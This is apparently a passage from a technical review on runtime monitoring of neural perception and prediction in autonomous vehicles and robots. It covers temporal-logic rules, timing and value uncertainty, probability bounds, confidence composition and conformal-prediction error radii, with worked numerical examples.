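A rule in signal temporal logic refers to a fixed list of signals. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) notes that an engineer can encode a fixed number of objects this way, but not an arbitrary number per frame. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) solves this with quantifiers, which express "for every object in this frame" and "there is an object in this frame". A rule can then refer to an object's class, the detector's confidence in it, and the ID that a tracking program gives it so that the monitor can recognise it in later frames. A TQTL rule can also store the time or frame number at one point in the rule and measure how much time has passed at another.

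One requirement from Hekmatnejad and colleagues is that a new object receives a class within one second and keeps that class until the object disappears. They show a sequence from the KITTI driving dataset in which a detector labels someone a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the next, which breaks the requirement. A more lenient version would accept the right class in four frames out of five.

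TQTL cannot describe where objects are relative to each other. Spatio-temporal quality logic, which PerceMon uses, adds the boxes the detector draws around objects, along with their areas, overlaps and distances. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' extension, spatio-temporal perception logic, can express checks such as "objects do not jump across the image between frames" and "every three-dimensional box contains at least one laser point". The laser-point check can expose a ghost without knowledge of the true scene, but not a missed object, which has no box to check.

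The quantifiers increase the computation needed for monitoring. A rule that compares two objects may need up to 100 comparisons in a frame with ten objects, and a rule about three objects may need 1,000. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a part of their logic that a program can check in polynomial time, but their algorithm works on recorded data. They also ran their checks on the human-made labels of public driving datasets and found inconsistencies, which matters for error bounds because engineers measure a network's errors against such labels.

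### PerceMon in the CARLA simulator

PerceMon checks such rules while the system runs. It receives one frame at a time, each with a timestamp and a list of objects with their IDs, classes, confidences and boxes. It stores only as many frames as the rule needs. If the rule refers to the future, PerceMon has to wait for a few later frames, which delays the verdict. The verdict is either true or false, with no margin from which a monitor could subtract an error radius, so if a rule sets a confidence threshold of 0.8, a change from 0.81 to 0.79 can reverse the result.

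Balakrishnan and colleagues connected the tool to CARLA, a driving simulator, with the YOLO network as detector and the SORT program as tracker. In one scenario a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset, and in the other a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. One of the two rules they monitored concerns consistent detection:

for every object i in the current frame: if its confidence is above 0.8 and it is not near the edge of the image, then object i was also in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7

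This rule checks only objects the detector reports in the current frame. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in frames 1 and 2, misses them in frames 3 and 4, and finds them again in frame 5. The rule holds in frames 3 and 4 because there is no detected pedestrian to check, and fails only in frame 5, after the miss is over. The reverse rule, which requires every object confidently detected in the previous frame to still be present, would fail in frame 3. But both rules also fail when the detector has made no mistake. The reverse rule fails when a pedestrian walks behind a van, and the original fails when one steps out from behind it.

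The other rule requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%, but the printed formula contains an error. For an object i, it requires the previous frame to contain an object j such that *if* j is the same object as i, then their boxes overlap. Any object other than i meets this condition, because an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. In a frame with several objects, the formula therefore holds even if one of them jumps across the image. Replacing "if … then" with "and" gives the intended rule.

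Balakrishnan and colleagues added up to ten other vehicles to the scenarios and measured the computing time per frame.

| Average number of objects | Consistent detection | Overlapping boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0070 ms | 0.0073 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

At ten frames per second the monitor has 100 ms per frame, so these rules are fast enough to run live, although going from five objects to ten made them roughly 30 to 40 times slower. The experiment measured only speed, not how many of the detector's errors the rules caught or how many false alarms they raised.

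### What consistency cannot reveal

Checks across frames can expose an object that flickers, changes class or moves impossibly fast, but not an error that stays the same. If a detector misses a pedestrian at a crossing in every frame, its output is identical to its output for an empty crossing, so a monitor that uses only this output has to give the same verdict for both. The same problem arises when the detector gives a pedestrian the same wrong label in every frame.

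The monitor needs other information to tell the two crossings apart, such as a second sensor or the activity inside the network. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests the use of network activity on CenterPoint, a detector that works on laser scans. It computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles for each channel in three of CenterPoint's layers, which gives 3,200 numbers per frame. A small second network receives these numbers for up to eight successive frames and estimates whether the detector is currently missing a road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. *TRIM* counts an object as missed if there is no detection of the right class within 3 m, so some of the "misses" are badly placed detections.

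The best monitor used four frames and two of the three layers. On 6,019 test frames from the nuScenes driving dataset, 918 of which contained a miss, it ranked a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one 70.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the comparable single-frame monitor and 50% for guessing. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also had to raise an alarm on 75.9% of the frames without one. Only about 870 of its roughly 4,740 alarms, or 18%, would then be correct, while 15% of all frames contain a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues present the method as an extra signal that takes little computation, and these results would not support using it alone to certify safety.

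The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, at 43.6%. A missed object may produce no candidate detection, and therefore no low confidence score. Yatbaz and colleagues also suspect that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence in the frame. A tracker's internal signals have a similar weakness. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reports short delays and few false alarms on four video benchmarks, but the method can react late or not at all if the signal stays stable while the tracker drifts off its target.

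### How many yes-or-no readings are enough

If an engineer can put an upper limit on the number of wrong readings, a monitor can still reach conclusions with certainty from yes-or-no data. Ferguson and colleagues prove such a result in EDMon, their logic for monitoring over unreliable channels. If at most l readings in a sequence are corrupted, k + l is the smallest number of observations of an event that guarantees it really occurred at least k times.

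The evidence is sufficient because at most l of the k + l observations can be false, which leaves at least k real ones. It is the weakest sufficient evidence because if a test accepts a sequence with fewer than k + l observations, up to l of them may be false, and the event may have occurred fewer than k times. Stricter tests are also sufficient, including one that never accepts anything, but they miss violations the monitor could have reported with certainty.

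For example, suppose a monitor checks the rule "no pedestrian has been on the crossing" using five readings, at most two of which are wrong. One real sighting breaks the rule, so k = 1, and the error limit gives l = 2. The monitor therefore needs three sightings to be sure that at least one is real.

| Readings | Observed sightings | Possible real sightings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, yes, yes, no, no | 2 | 0 to 4 | unknown |
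| yes, yes, no, yes, no | 3 | 1 to 5 | violated |
| no, no, no, no, no | 0 | 0 to 2 | unknown |

With these limits the monitor can never certify the rule, because even five negative readings may hide two real sightings. A companion theorem gives the exact threshold. The monitor can conclude that the event occurred fewer than k + l times only if it observed the event fewer than k times. With k = 1 and l = 2, observing no events proves only that fewer than three occurred.

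The result applies to events that depend on a single moment. Suppose the event is "a pedestrian is present in this frame and the next", and the true sequence is yes, no, yes, no, so the event never occurs. If an error changes the second reading to yes, the monitor observes the event twice, starting in frames 1 and 2. One corrupted reading creates two false observations, so k + l = 2 observations are not enough to prove one occurrence.

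The limit l applies to the total number of errors in all readings received so far, not to the percentage of readings that are wrong. A detector that misses the same pedestrian for ten frames adds ten errors to this total. The logic does not establish how many errors a network will make.

A second channel can provide more certainty. Suppose one channel may swap two neighbouring readings, another may corrupt one reading, and both deliver "pedestrian, cyclist, car". If the first two true labels had been in the opposite order, the corrupting channel would have had to corrupt two readings to deliver this sequence. Ferguson and colleagues prove that in such cases all the readings except the last are certain. The last is uncertain because the first channel may have swapped it with the reading after it.

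### Late readings

If a robot and a pedestrian approach each other at 3 m/s and processing takes 0.2 s, the clearance shrinks by 0.6 m between the camera's picture and the verdict. More generally, if the network's error is at most e, the closing speed at most v and the delay at most δ, then

error in the current clearance ≤ e + v·δ

With e = 0.3 m, the total is 0.9 m. For an estimated clearance of 2.7 m, the monitor would certify a 2 m limit without the delay, because the true clearance would be at least 2.4 m. With the delay, the true clearance could be as low as 1.8 m, so the verdict is unknown. If the closing speed is known and the delay is known to within 0.02 s, the monitor can subtract the expected 0.6 m and allow only 0.06 m for the remaining uncertainty in the delay. This calculation requires a bound on how fast the quantity changes, so it cannot be used for yes-or-no readings, which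 can change instantly.

A timestamp on each image prevents this problem for a rule about the past. The monitor evaluates the rule for the moment the camera took the picture, so the verdict is right for that moment but arrives 0.2 s late. But the timestamp may be wrong. Suppose that at 10.0 s the monitor checks whether clearance was at least 2 m during the last second. A pedestrian was 1.8 m away at 9.05 s, and the smallest margin among the other readings is 0.5 m. If the timestamp is 0.1 s too early, the pedestrian reading is dated 8.95 s and falls outside the window. The robustness changes from −0.2 to 0.5, although every distance is exact. As with a missed pedestrian, the minimum now covers a different set of values, so the 1-Lipschitz bound does not apply.

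If timestamps may be wrong by up to 0.1 s, a monitor can get a safe lower bound for "always" by including every reading that may belong to the window, and an upper bound by including only the readings that certainly do. In the example, these bounds are −0.2 and 0.5, so the verdict is unknown.

### Uncertain timestamps

*Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues; extended version of a 2022 conference paper) presents algorithms for monitoring events whose times are known only to a given precision. Its tool, Monital, handles rules such as "a response occurs within 20 ms of a request". If Monital observes a response after 19.8 ms and the measured interval may be off by 0.5 ms, this observation alone cannot show whether the response was on time.

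Timing errors, like errors in distance, may combine a constant offset with fresh noise. In *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay*, Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues (2024) divide the delay in observing an event into a latency, which is unknown but the same for all events, and a jitter, which differs from event to event. In their example, event a must occur within 10 ms and event b must not occur within the first 20 ms. The monitor observes a at 17.3 ms and b at 27.1 ms. If both events met their requirements, a was delayed by at least 7.3 ms and b by less than 7.1 ms. Those delays differ by more than 0.2 ms, so if the jitter is below 0.2 ms, the system has violated at least one requirement, whatever the latency is.

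A monitor that treated the two delays as unrelated could not reach this verdict, because if each delay could be anywhere between 4.5 and 8.1 ms, for example, both events might have met their conditions. With a jitter of up to 0.3 ms, even the exact algorithm cannot reach a verdict if the latency may be between 7.0 and 7.1 ms. It reports this range, which shows an engineer that measuring the latency more precisely might allow a verdict.

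Fränzle and colleagues assume that jitter never changes the order of events, and they do not consider clocks that run at slightly different speeds. They also assume that the events themselves are correct, and they leave combining uncertain times with uncertain values for later work.

### Errors in value and time together

*Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) defines a robustness that covers both value errors and time shifts. Ordinary robustness is the largest value error a signal can tolerate, and temporal robustness is the largest time shift. The combined version is a set of pairs, each containing a value error and a time shift. The rule must hold for every combination of errors and shifts up to the sizes in a pair. The set includes only Pareto-optimal pairs, in which neither number can grow without the other shrinking.

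For the robot with an estimated clearance of 2.7 m, a limit of 2 m and a closing speed of 3 m/s, each frame of delay uses up 0.3 m of the margin. At ten frames per second, the pairs for the condition at the current moment are:

| Tolerated time shift | Tolerated distance error |
|---|---|
| none | 0.7 m |
| 1 frame | 0.4 m |
| 2 frames | 0.1 m |

The robot can tolerate an error of 0.7 m alone or a delay of two frames alone. An error of 0.3 m combined with a delay of two frames is within both limits, but it can reduce the true clearance to 1.8 m. A monitor that checked each limit separately would wrongly report this case as safe.

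The table also shows why a fixed allowance in metres cannot replace the time shift. A delay of two frames would cause no distance error if the robot and the pedestrian stood still, but it would cause an error of 1.2 m at 6 m/s. Schön and Lindemann note more generally that the effect of a shift depends on how quickly the signal changes.

Their definition allows a different shift for each signal. In an example with an F-16 fighter jet, the two horizontal coordinates and the altitude can each shift by up to 50 time steps in either direction. A robot may need different shifts if its clearance comes from a slow camera network and its speed from a fast wheel sensor. But each signal's shift is constant over the whole run, so the definition does not cover frame-to-frame jitter.

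The full set of pairs is difficult to calculate for most rules, so Schön and Lindemann also give a method that starts with the predicates and combines their sets according to the structure of the rule. They prove that this method never overstates the tolerated errors. A monitor that uses it may output "unknown" more often than necessary, but it does not certify a combination of errors that could break the rule.

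## How error probabilities combine

The error bounds described so far hold only while every error stays within its radius. For a neural network, engineers can usually show only that most errors do. In this section, an excess is an error in a single frame that makes the estimated margin too high by more than the radius. Even if only 1% of frames have an excess, far more than 1% of windows may contain one.

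### From one frame to a window

Take a window of 17 frames in which each frame has an excess with probability 0.01. If the frames are independent, the probabilities of having no excess multiply, so the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁷ = 1 − 0.843 = 0.157

Without independence, the union bound still applies. For any two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

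If each frame has an excess with probability 0.01, the probability that a window of 17 frames contains at least one excess is at most the sum of the frame probabilities, 17 × 0.01 = 0.17. It equals 0.17 if no window ever contains more than one excess. The probability is at least 0.01, because the first frame alone has an excess that often, and it equals 0.01 if excesses always occur in all 17 frames together.

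Consecutive camera frames usually lie between full dependence and independence, because whatever misled the network in one frame is likely, but not certain, to mislead it in the next. Suppose that a frame with an excess is followed by another with probability 0.8. To keep the overall rate at 0.01, a new run of excesses must start after a good frame with probability 0.01 × 0.2 ÷ 0.99 = 0.00202. The probability of at least one excess in the window is then

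1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.00202)¹⁶ = 0.042

There are just as many bad frames as before, but they are concentrated in fewer windows.

Persistent errors have the opposite effect when a wrong verdict requires an error in every frame. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, the probability that it misses them in five consecutive frames is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 if the errors are independent, but 0.1 if all five frames fail together. A monitor designed assuming independent errors could therefore give false assurance 10,000 times as often as planned.

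An excess also matters less for "always" than for "at some time". The lower bound for "always" is the smallest frame bound, so it can be above the true minimum only if the frame with the smallest true margin has an excess. If the probability of that is 0.01, the bound is wrong with probability at most 0.01, however the frames depend on one another. But the error rate may be higher in that frame, because a pedestrian who is very close may be partly outside the image. For "at some time", an excess in any frame can raise the maximum, so the relevant probability is that of an excess in at least one frame of the window.

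### Bounds for "and" and "or" without independence

Suppose that condition A holds with probability p and condition B with probability q, and nothing is known about how they are related. Then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

max(p, q) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, p + q)

Suppose conditions A and B have probabilities p and q. The probability of "A and B" is at most min(p, q), because both conditions cannot be more likely to hold together than either is alone. It is at least p + q − 1, because P(A and B) = p + q − P(A or B) and P(A or B) is at most 1. The probability of "A or B" is at most p + q, by the union bound, and at least max(p, q), because "A or B" is true whenever either condition is.

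If the clearance condition holds with probability 0.95 and the speed condition with probability 0.90, the results are:

| Rule | Lowest possible | Independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance and speed | 0.85 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| Clearance or speed | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1 |

Assuming that errors are independent gives close to the highest possible error probability for "and", but it can give one that is far too low for "or". In this example, the chance that both conditions fail is 0.5% if they fail independently, but it could be 5% if they don't.

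### Splitting an error budget

An engineer can also start by limiting the chance of any excess in the whole window. If that limit is 10%, the union bound allows each of the 17 frames a chance of 10% ÷ 17, or about 0.59%. The radius must grow to make excesses that rare. The table assumes an error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m. The second row uses Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, under which an error exceeds k standard deviations with probability at most 1/(1 + k²).

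| What is known about the error | Radius for a 10% chance | Radius for a 0.59% chance |
|---|---|---|
| It has a normal distribution | 0.13 m | 0.25 m |
| Only its average and standard deviation | 0.30 m | 1.30 m |

If the estimated clearance is 2.2 m in every frame and errors are normally distributed, a monitor could certify a 2 m limit with the smaller radius but not the larger one. Proving independence would hardly help, because it raises the allowed failure probability per frame only to 0.62% and shortens the radius for normal errors by less than 2 mm. If the frames always failed together, each could use the full 10%. The union bound is therefore most conservative when errors persist across frames, and engineers can avoid using it by calibrating on the largest error in each window.

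The shares can differ as long as they add up to 10%, so a foggy frame can have a larger one. Adding conditions makes the average share smaller. A rule that uses both clearance and speed over 17 frames has 34 values to cover, so the average share is 0.29%.

### Error rates of a monitor built from detectors

For yes-or-no readings, the same calculations give the error rate of a complete monitor. *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2020) applies them to an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Once a second, a detector outputs "visible", "not visible" or "unknown". The monitor raises an alarm if one reading is "unknown" or "not visible" and the next d readings are all "not visible".

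Suppose the pipeline really is out of view for all d + 1 readings. Let f be the probability that the detector wrongly outputs "visible" and u the probability that it outputs "unknown". The first reading is compatible with an alarm with probability 1 − f, and each later one with probability 1 − f − u. If the detector's errors are independent once the true state is given, these probabilities multiply, and

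probability of a missed alarm = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − f − u)ᵈ

For f = 0.1, u = 0 and d = 10, the probability of missing a real loss is 1 − 0.9¹¹ = 0.686. One false sighting cancels the alarm, so a detector that is right 90% of the time produces a monitor that misses more than two-thirds of real losses. Reducing f to 0.01 lowers this probability to 0.105. The paper's discussion gives 0.651 and 0.096, which are the values for ten readings rather than eleven.

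Ruchkin and colleagues did not expect such high rates, and suggest changing the rule to tolerate some sightings. A monitor that allowed up to two "visible" readings out of eleven would miss only 9% of losses at f = 0.1, but it would also raise an alarm when the pipeline really had come back into view for a second or two.

The method needs labelled detector readings but no recordings of the monitor. This helps when the dangerous event is rare, because estimating the missed-alarm rate directly requires many real losses that last eleven seconds. In 73 simulated missions totalling 7.7 hours, readings without a pipeline were 1.58 times as common as losses of that length. With all the data, the typical error across values of d from 2 to 30 was 0.015 for the composed estimate and 0.013 for the direct estimate. With little data, the composed estimate was more accurate.

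In another test, the researchers made errors persist by raising the chance of a wrong reading from 0.1 towards 0.5 as more of the last five readings gave the same output. With the strongest persistence, the composed estimate of missed alarms was more than 0.1 above the direct one. An overestimate is expected, because when "not visible" readings tend to follow one another, the product underestimates the probability of an unbroken run of them. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore regard their estimate as a cautious upper bound for the two error rates they study. It would not be cautious for an error that requires a long run of wrong readings. The noise was artificial, so the test cannot show how strongly a real network's errors persist.

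*Supplementary Materials for Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for combining different detectors. If two independent detectors each miss their target 10% of the time, together they miss "both targets are present" with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The probability of a false report also depends on which targets are present. If each detector also reports an absent target 10% of the time, they falsely report that both are present with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 when both are absent, but 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 when only one is absent. The overall false-report rate depends on how often each case occurs.

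### Combining confidence scores

Some monitors output a confidence between 0 and 1. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes how to combine such outputs for systems proved safe under stated assumptions. One monitor might estimate the probability that the system started in a suitable state, and another the probability that it moves as its model predicts. The combined confidence estimates the probability that both assumptions hold and the safety proof therefore applies.

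A monitor is calibrated if its confidence matches the observed frequency, so that assumptions given a confidence of 0.8 hold 80% of the time. The paper measures the average and largest deviations from this ideal, and the largest overconfidence.

The simplest combination is the product of two confidences, M₁M₂. Its average error has a proven bound under these conditions:

- The largest calibration errors of the two monitors are at most e₁ and e₂.
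- For a given combined confidence, the two assumptions are independent.
- For a given output of one monitor, the combined confidence carries no further information about that monitor's assumption.
- Fixing the combined confidence does not increase the variance of either monitor's output.

The average error of the product is then at most

max( 4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂ )

With e₁ = e₂ = 0.05 and both standard deviations equal to 0.2, the bound is 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025, or about 0.14. For a weighted average of the two confidences, the proven bound is never below 0.5. If one assumption is certain to hold and the other is certain to fail, an equally weighted average gives 0.5, even though the chance that both hold is zero.

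The paper also bounds the product's overconfidence, but loosely. Even for two perfectly calibrated monitors, the bound is 0.25. It allows both monitors to output 0.5 when their product is 0.5, which is impossible, because if one outputs 0.5 the other must output 1. Taking this into account gives a tighter result. For a combined confidence x and perfectly calibrated monitors, the independence conditions and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

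P(both hold) = E[M₁] · E[M₂] ≥ (E[√(M₁M₂)])² = x

where the averages cover the cases with combined confidence x. The product is therefore never overconfident in this case. With calibration errors, the same argument limits the overconfidence to e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂. For e₁ = e₂ = 0.05, this is 0.0975, compared with 0.30 from the paper's formula.

These results require the assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues call this condition conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. For "and", a shared cause makes the product too cautious. If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9 and always fail together, both hold with probability 0.9, not 0.81. Their exception for shared causes is correct for "or", for example when a system needs only one of two sensors. If each sensor works with probability 0.9, independence gives a 0.99 probability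 that at least one works, but if they fail only when fog disables both, the true probability is 0.9.

The team tested two monitors on each of two simulated systems. An underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps, and an underwater vehicle had to stay within range of a pipeline despite a fin that sometimes jammed. The data came from 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle. The team calibrated the monitors on half the data and tested them on the rest. The table compares each confidence with the actual safety outcome, averaged over 20 random splits. Negative overconfidence means that the monitor underestimated the chance of safety in every range of confidence.

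| Confidence | Car: average error | Car: largest overconfidence | Vehicle: average error | Vehicle: largest overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Square of the product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
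| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
| Bayesian update | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.140 | 0.220 |

The product did better than either monitor alone on all four measures. According to the paper's text, most combinations have a higher average error than the single monitors, but its figures show the opposite for the car and a mixed result for the vehicle. Logistic regression did best overall, but it needs joint recordings of both monitors and both assumptions, whereas engineers can calibrate the product's inputs separately.

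The theorem gives only a loose bound for these monitors. For the car, their largest calibration errors were 0.157 and 0.322, so the bound on the product's average error is at least 0.53. The team measured an error of only 0.087 when it compared the product with the assumptions themselves. Tuning the monitors to be more cautious removed the product's overconfidence for the vehicle but raised its average error from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, the same tuning barely changed the overconfidence, because the second monitor became less cautious at confidences above 0.9.

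### Rules that contain a probability

Probabilistic signal temporal logic lets an engineer write the required probability into the rule, as in "with probability at least 0.99, the distance stays above the minimum for the next ten seconds". Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, present a tool that monitors such rules:

1. Before deployment, it compares sensor readings with true values and computes the errors, either as differences or as ratios.
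2. It fits a noise model to these errors. The user chooses between a standard distribution such as the normal, a mixture of normal distributions, and random draws from the recorded errors.
3. For each new reading, it draws many possible true values from the model and computes the rule's robustness for each.
4. It takes the share of positive results as the probability that the rule holds and adds a confidence interval.

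SENTIL estimates how likely a rule is to hold in cases where an interval monitor would output "unknown". In a simulated 15-minute drive, it calculated a 0.94 probability of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds, below the required 0.99, although the car was still within its lane limits. The uncertainty came from not knowing where pedestrians might walk. The car slowed down, and the estimate was back above 0.99 within 1.8 seconds. Quansah and Bonnah do not report how often such estimates matched what happened.

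The number of samples determines the estimate's precision. By a standard bound, estimating the model's probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes ln(2/0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 samples. Quansah and Bonnah tested the confidence intervals on artificial data with known probabilities. With 100 samples and a true probability of 0.1, the standard 95% interval contained the true value in 93.6% of trials, which agrees with an exact calculation. Another of their tables gives 95.3% for the same probability and confidence level but doesn't state the number of samples.

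These intervals measure only the error from drawing a limited number of samples, and they assume that the noise model is right. To see how much the noise model matters, suppose that the estimated clearance is 2.25 m in each of 17 frames, the limit is 2 m, and the error has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m. The rule "always at least 2 m" holds if no estimate is more than 0.25 m too high. The mixture in the table has a standard deviation of 0.05 m in 90% of cases and 0.278 m in the rest, which gives 0.1 m overall.

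| Noise model | New error in every frame | Same error in all frames |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Normal distribution | 0.900 | 0.994 |
| Mixture of two normal distributions | 0.729 | 0.982 |

All six answers use the same readings, average error and standard deviation, and all three distributions are available in SENTIL. If the required probability is 0.99, the rule passes in three cases and fails in the other three. A million samples would estimate the normal model's answer of 0.900 to within 0.001, even if the true probability were 0.729.

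Engineers can check the choice of distribution against the recorded errors, but they cannot recover the difference between the two columns from SENTIL's noise model. The published algorithm pools all the errors and discards their order, so the fitted model contains no information about whether an error persists from one frame to the next. Engineers have to keep the recordings as sequences to measure that persistence.

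## Error bounds calibrated from data

Split conformal prediction sets the error radius by ranking the errors that a network makes on recordings outside its training data. Engineers do not have to choose an error distribution or decide whether to account for persistent errors, as they do when they take the radius from a noise model.

### From held-out errors to a radius

The procedure has five steps:

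1. Engineers divide recorded episodes with known true states into a training set and a calibration set, and train the network only on the training set.
2. They run the network on each of the n calibration episodes and reduce its errors there to one number, the score. To guard against false assurance, the score measures how far the estimated margin lies above the true one.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest.
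4. They choose an allowed miss rate α and take the score at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the radius. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. At run time, the monitor subtracts this radius from its estimate.

With 1,000 calibration episodes and α = 0.10, the formula gives 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so the radius is the 901st smallest score.

The guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent episodes from the same source have this property. Leaving ties aside, the proof is short:

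1. Every ordering of the n calibration scores and the new score is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
2. The new score is at most the kth smallest calibration score exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower.
3. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α).

For 1,000 episodes, the 901st smallest score gives a probability of 901/1,001, or 90.01%. The 900th would give 89.91%, just under 90%. Ties can only raise the probability. The proof does not assume that the network is accurate, but a network with large errors gets a large radius.

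A calibration set may be too small for the chosen α. With eight episodes and α = 0.10, the radius should be the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores, so the only valid radius is infinite. A finite radius at this α requires at least nine episodes. Hoxha and colleagues' formula uses the largest score in such cases, which for eight episodes guarantees coverage of only 8/9, or 88.9%. This does not affect their experiments, which use at least 1,000 calibration episodes.

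Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* that the probability is taken over both the random choice of calibration set and the new episode. An engineer has only one calibration set, and its errors may be unusually small. For n independent calibration episodes, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). With α = 0.10, that is 0.9 percentage points for 1,000 episodes and 3 points for 99.

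### One radius for all conditions and frames

A rule usually needs many estimates to be right at once. Engineers can cover them all by using the largest error in the window as the score:

S = max over predicates j and frames t of (estimated margin − true margin) / σⱼ

The constant σⱼ puts the predicates on a common scale. If C is the calibrated radius, S ≤ C means that no margin is overestimated by more than C·σⱼ. A single quantile therefore covers all predicates and frames together with probability 1 − α, without a union bound.

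The saving is largest when errors occur together. In an example with nine calibration windows and α = 0.20, the largest overestimates in one foggy window are 0.6 for clearance and 0.5 for speed, and neither exceeds 0.25 in the other eight. A union bound gives each condition a miss rate of 0.10, so each radius must be the largest of that condition's nine errors, which gives 0.6 and 0.5. Calibrating the maximum over both conditions uses the eighth smallest score, which is at most 0.25 because the foggy window counts as one miss instead of two.

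The method also adapts to persistent errors without modeling them, because the recorded windows reflect how errors in successive frames are related.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) sets each scaling constant to the largest error on separate trajectories, such as the training data. If these constants are 0.5 m for clearance and 8 m for the rewritten time-to-collision margin, multiplying them by C = 0.6 gives radii of 0.3 m and 4.8 m.

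As in interval semantics, lower bounds on all the margins give valid lower bounds for every rule at the same time. However, a speed error can enlarge the radius for a rule that uses only clearance. Hoxha and colleagues avoid this by storing the calibration errors and recomputing the quantile for the conditions in the current rule. This needs no new recordings, but the guarantee then applies to only one rule at a time. If an operator checks ten rules with ten separate 90% radii, the union bound allows for an error in at least one of them every time.

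### One moment or a whole episode

Frames from the same episode resemble one another, so 1,000 episodes of 100 frames do not provide 100,000 exchangeable cases. Hoxha and colleagues treat each episode as one case and offer two guarantees. For the single-moment guarantee, they pick one frame at random from each calibration episode and use its score. For the whole-episode guarantee, they use the largest score from any frame in the episode.

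Brief failures can make the whole-episode radius much larger than the single-moment radius. Suppose 15% of episodes contain a burst of three frames in which the network overestimates clearance by 5 m, and all other errors are at most 0.3 m. With 100 frames per episode, only 0.45% of frames fall in a burst, so a single-moment radius for α = 0.10 would normally be at most 0.3 m. But 15% of episodes have a largest error of 5 m, so the whole-episode radius would normally be 5 m. For one of Hoxha and colleagues' vision monitors, switching from the single-moment to the whole-episode guarantee raised the radius from 0.38 to 6.67 and cut the share of certified moments from 95.8% to 49.1%.

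The smaller radius gives a weaker guarantee. At a 10% miss rate, a 100-frame episode may contain ten invalid bounds on average, and every episode may contain at least one. The single-moment guarantee also applies only to a moment chosen at random. If a robot consults its monitor only when a pedestrian is close, the network may be less accurate at those moments, and the guarantee does not cover them. The whole-episode guarantee still applies, because its bounds hold at every moment in at least 90% of episodes.

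### Calibrating the rule or its signals

Lindemann and colleagues compare two places to apply the calibration. Their monitors receive exact past states and use a network to forecast future ones. The errors therefore come from forecasting instead of perception, but the same ranking argument applies.

Direct calibration uses the error in the rule's robustness as the score. The monitor then subtracts the resulting radius from the estimated robustness. Indirect calibration first bounds the error in each state. The monitor then finds each predicate's lowest value within those bounds and evaluates the rule on these values.

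The robot's crossing shows why the direct radius can be smaller. The clearance estimate is 0.3 m too high in two frames, so the largest overestimate in the window is 0.3. The whole rule's robustness is 0.2 on the estimates and 0.3 on the true values, so the direct score is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Taking minima and maxima cannot increase the largest overestimate, so direct calibration never gives a larger radius than calibrating one unscaled radius for all margins on the same episodes.

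Lindemann and colleagues' indirect method is even more cautious, because it calibrates each time step separately and divides the allowed miss rate among them. They tested it on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. With 5,680 calibration flights and a 5% miss rate, direct calibration uses the 5,397th smallest error. Indirect calibration allows each time step a miss rate of 0.025%, so it uses the largest of the 5,680 errors at that step. With fewer than 3,999 flights, its radius would have been infinite.

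On 100 test flights, neither method certified a violation. The direct lower bound was valid on 96 flights, close to the 95% target, and the indirect bounds were visibly looser. In a second test with a simulated self-driving car, the team had 200 calibration runs and tried only the direct method. By their formula, 200 runs at a 5% miss rate would support indirect bounds for at most ten time steps.

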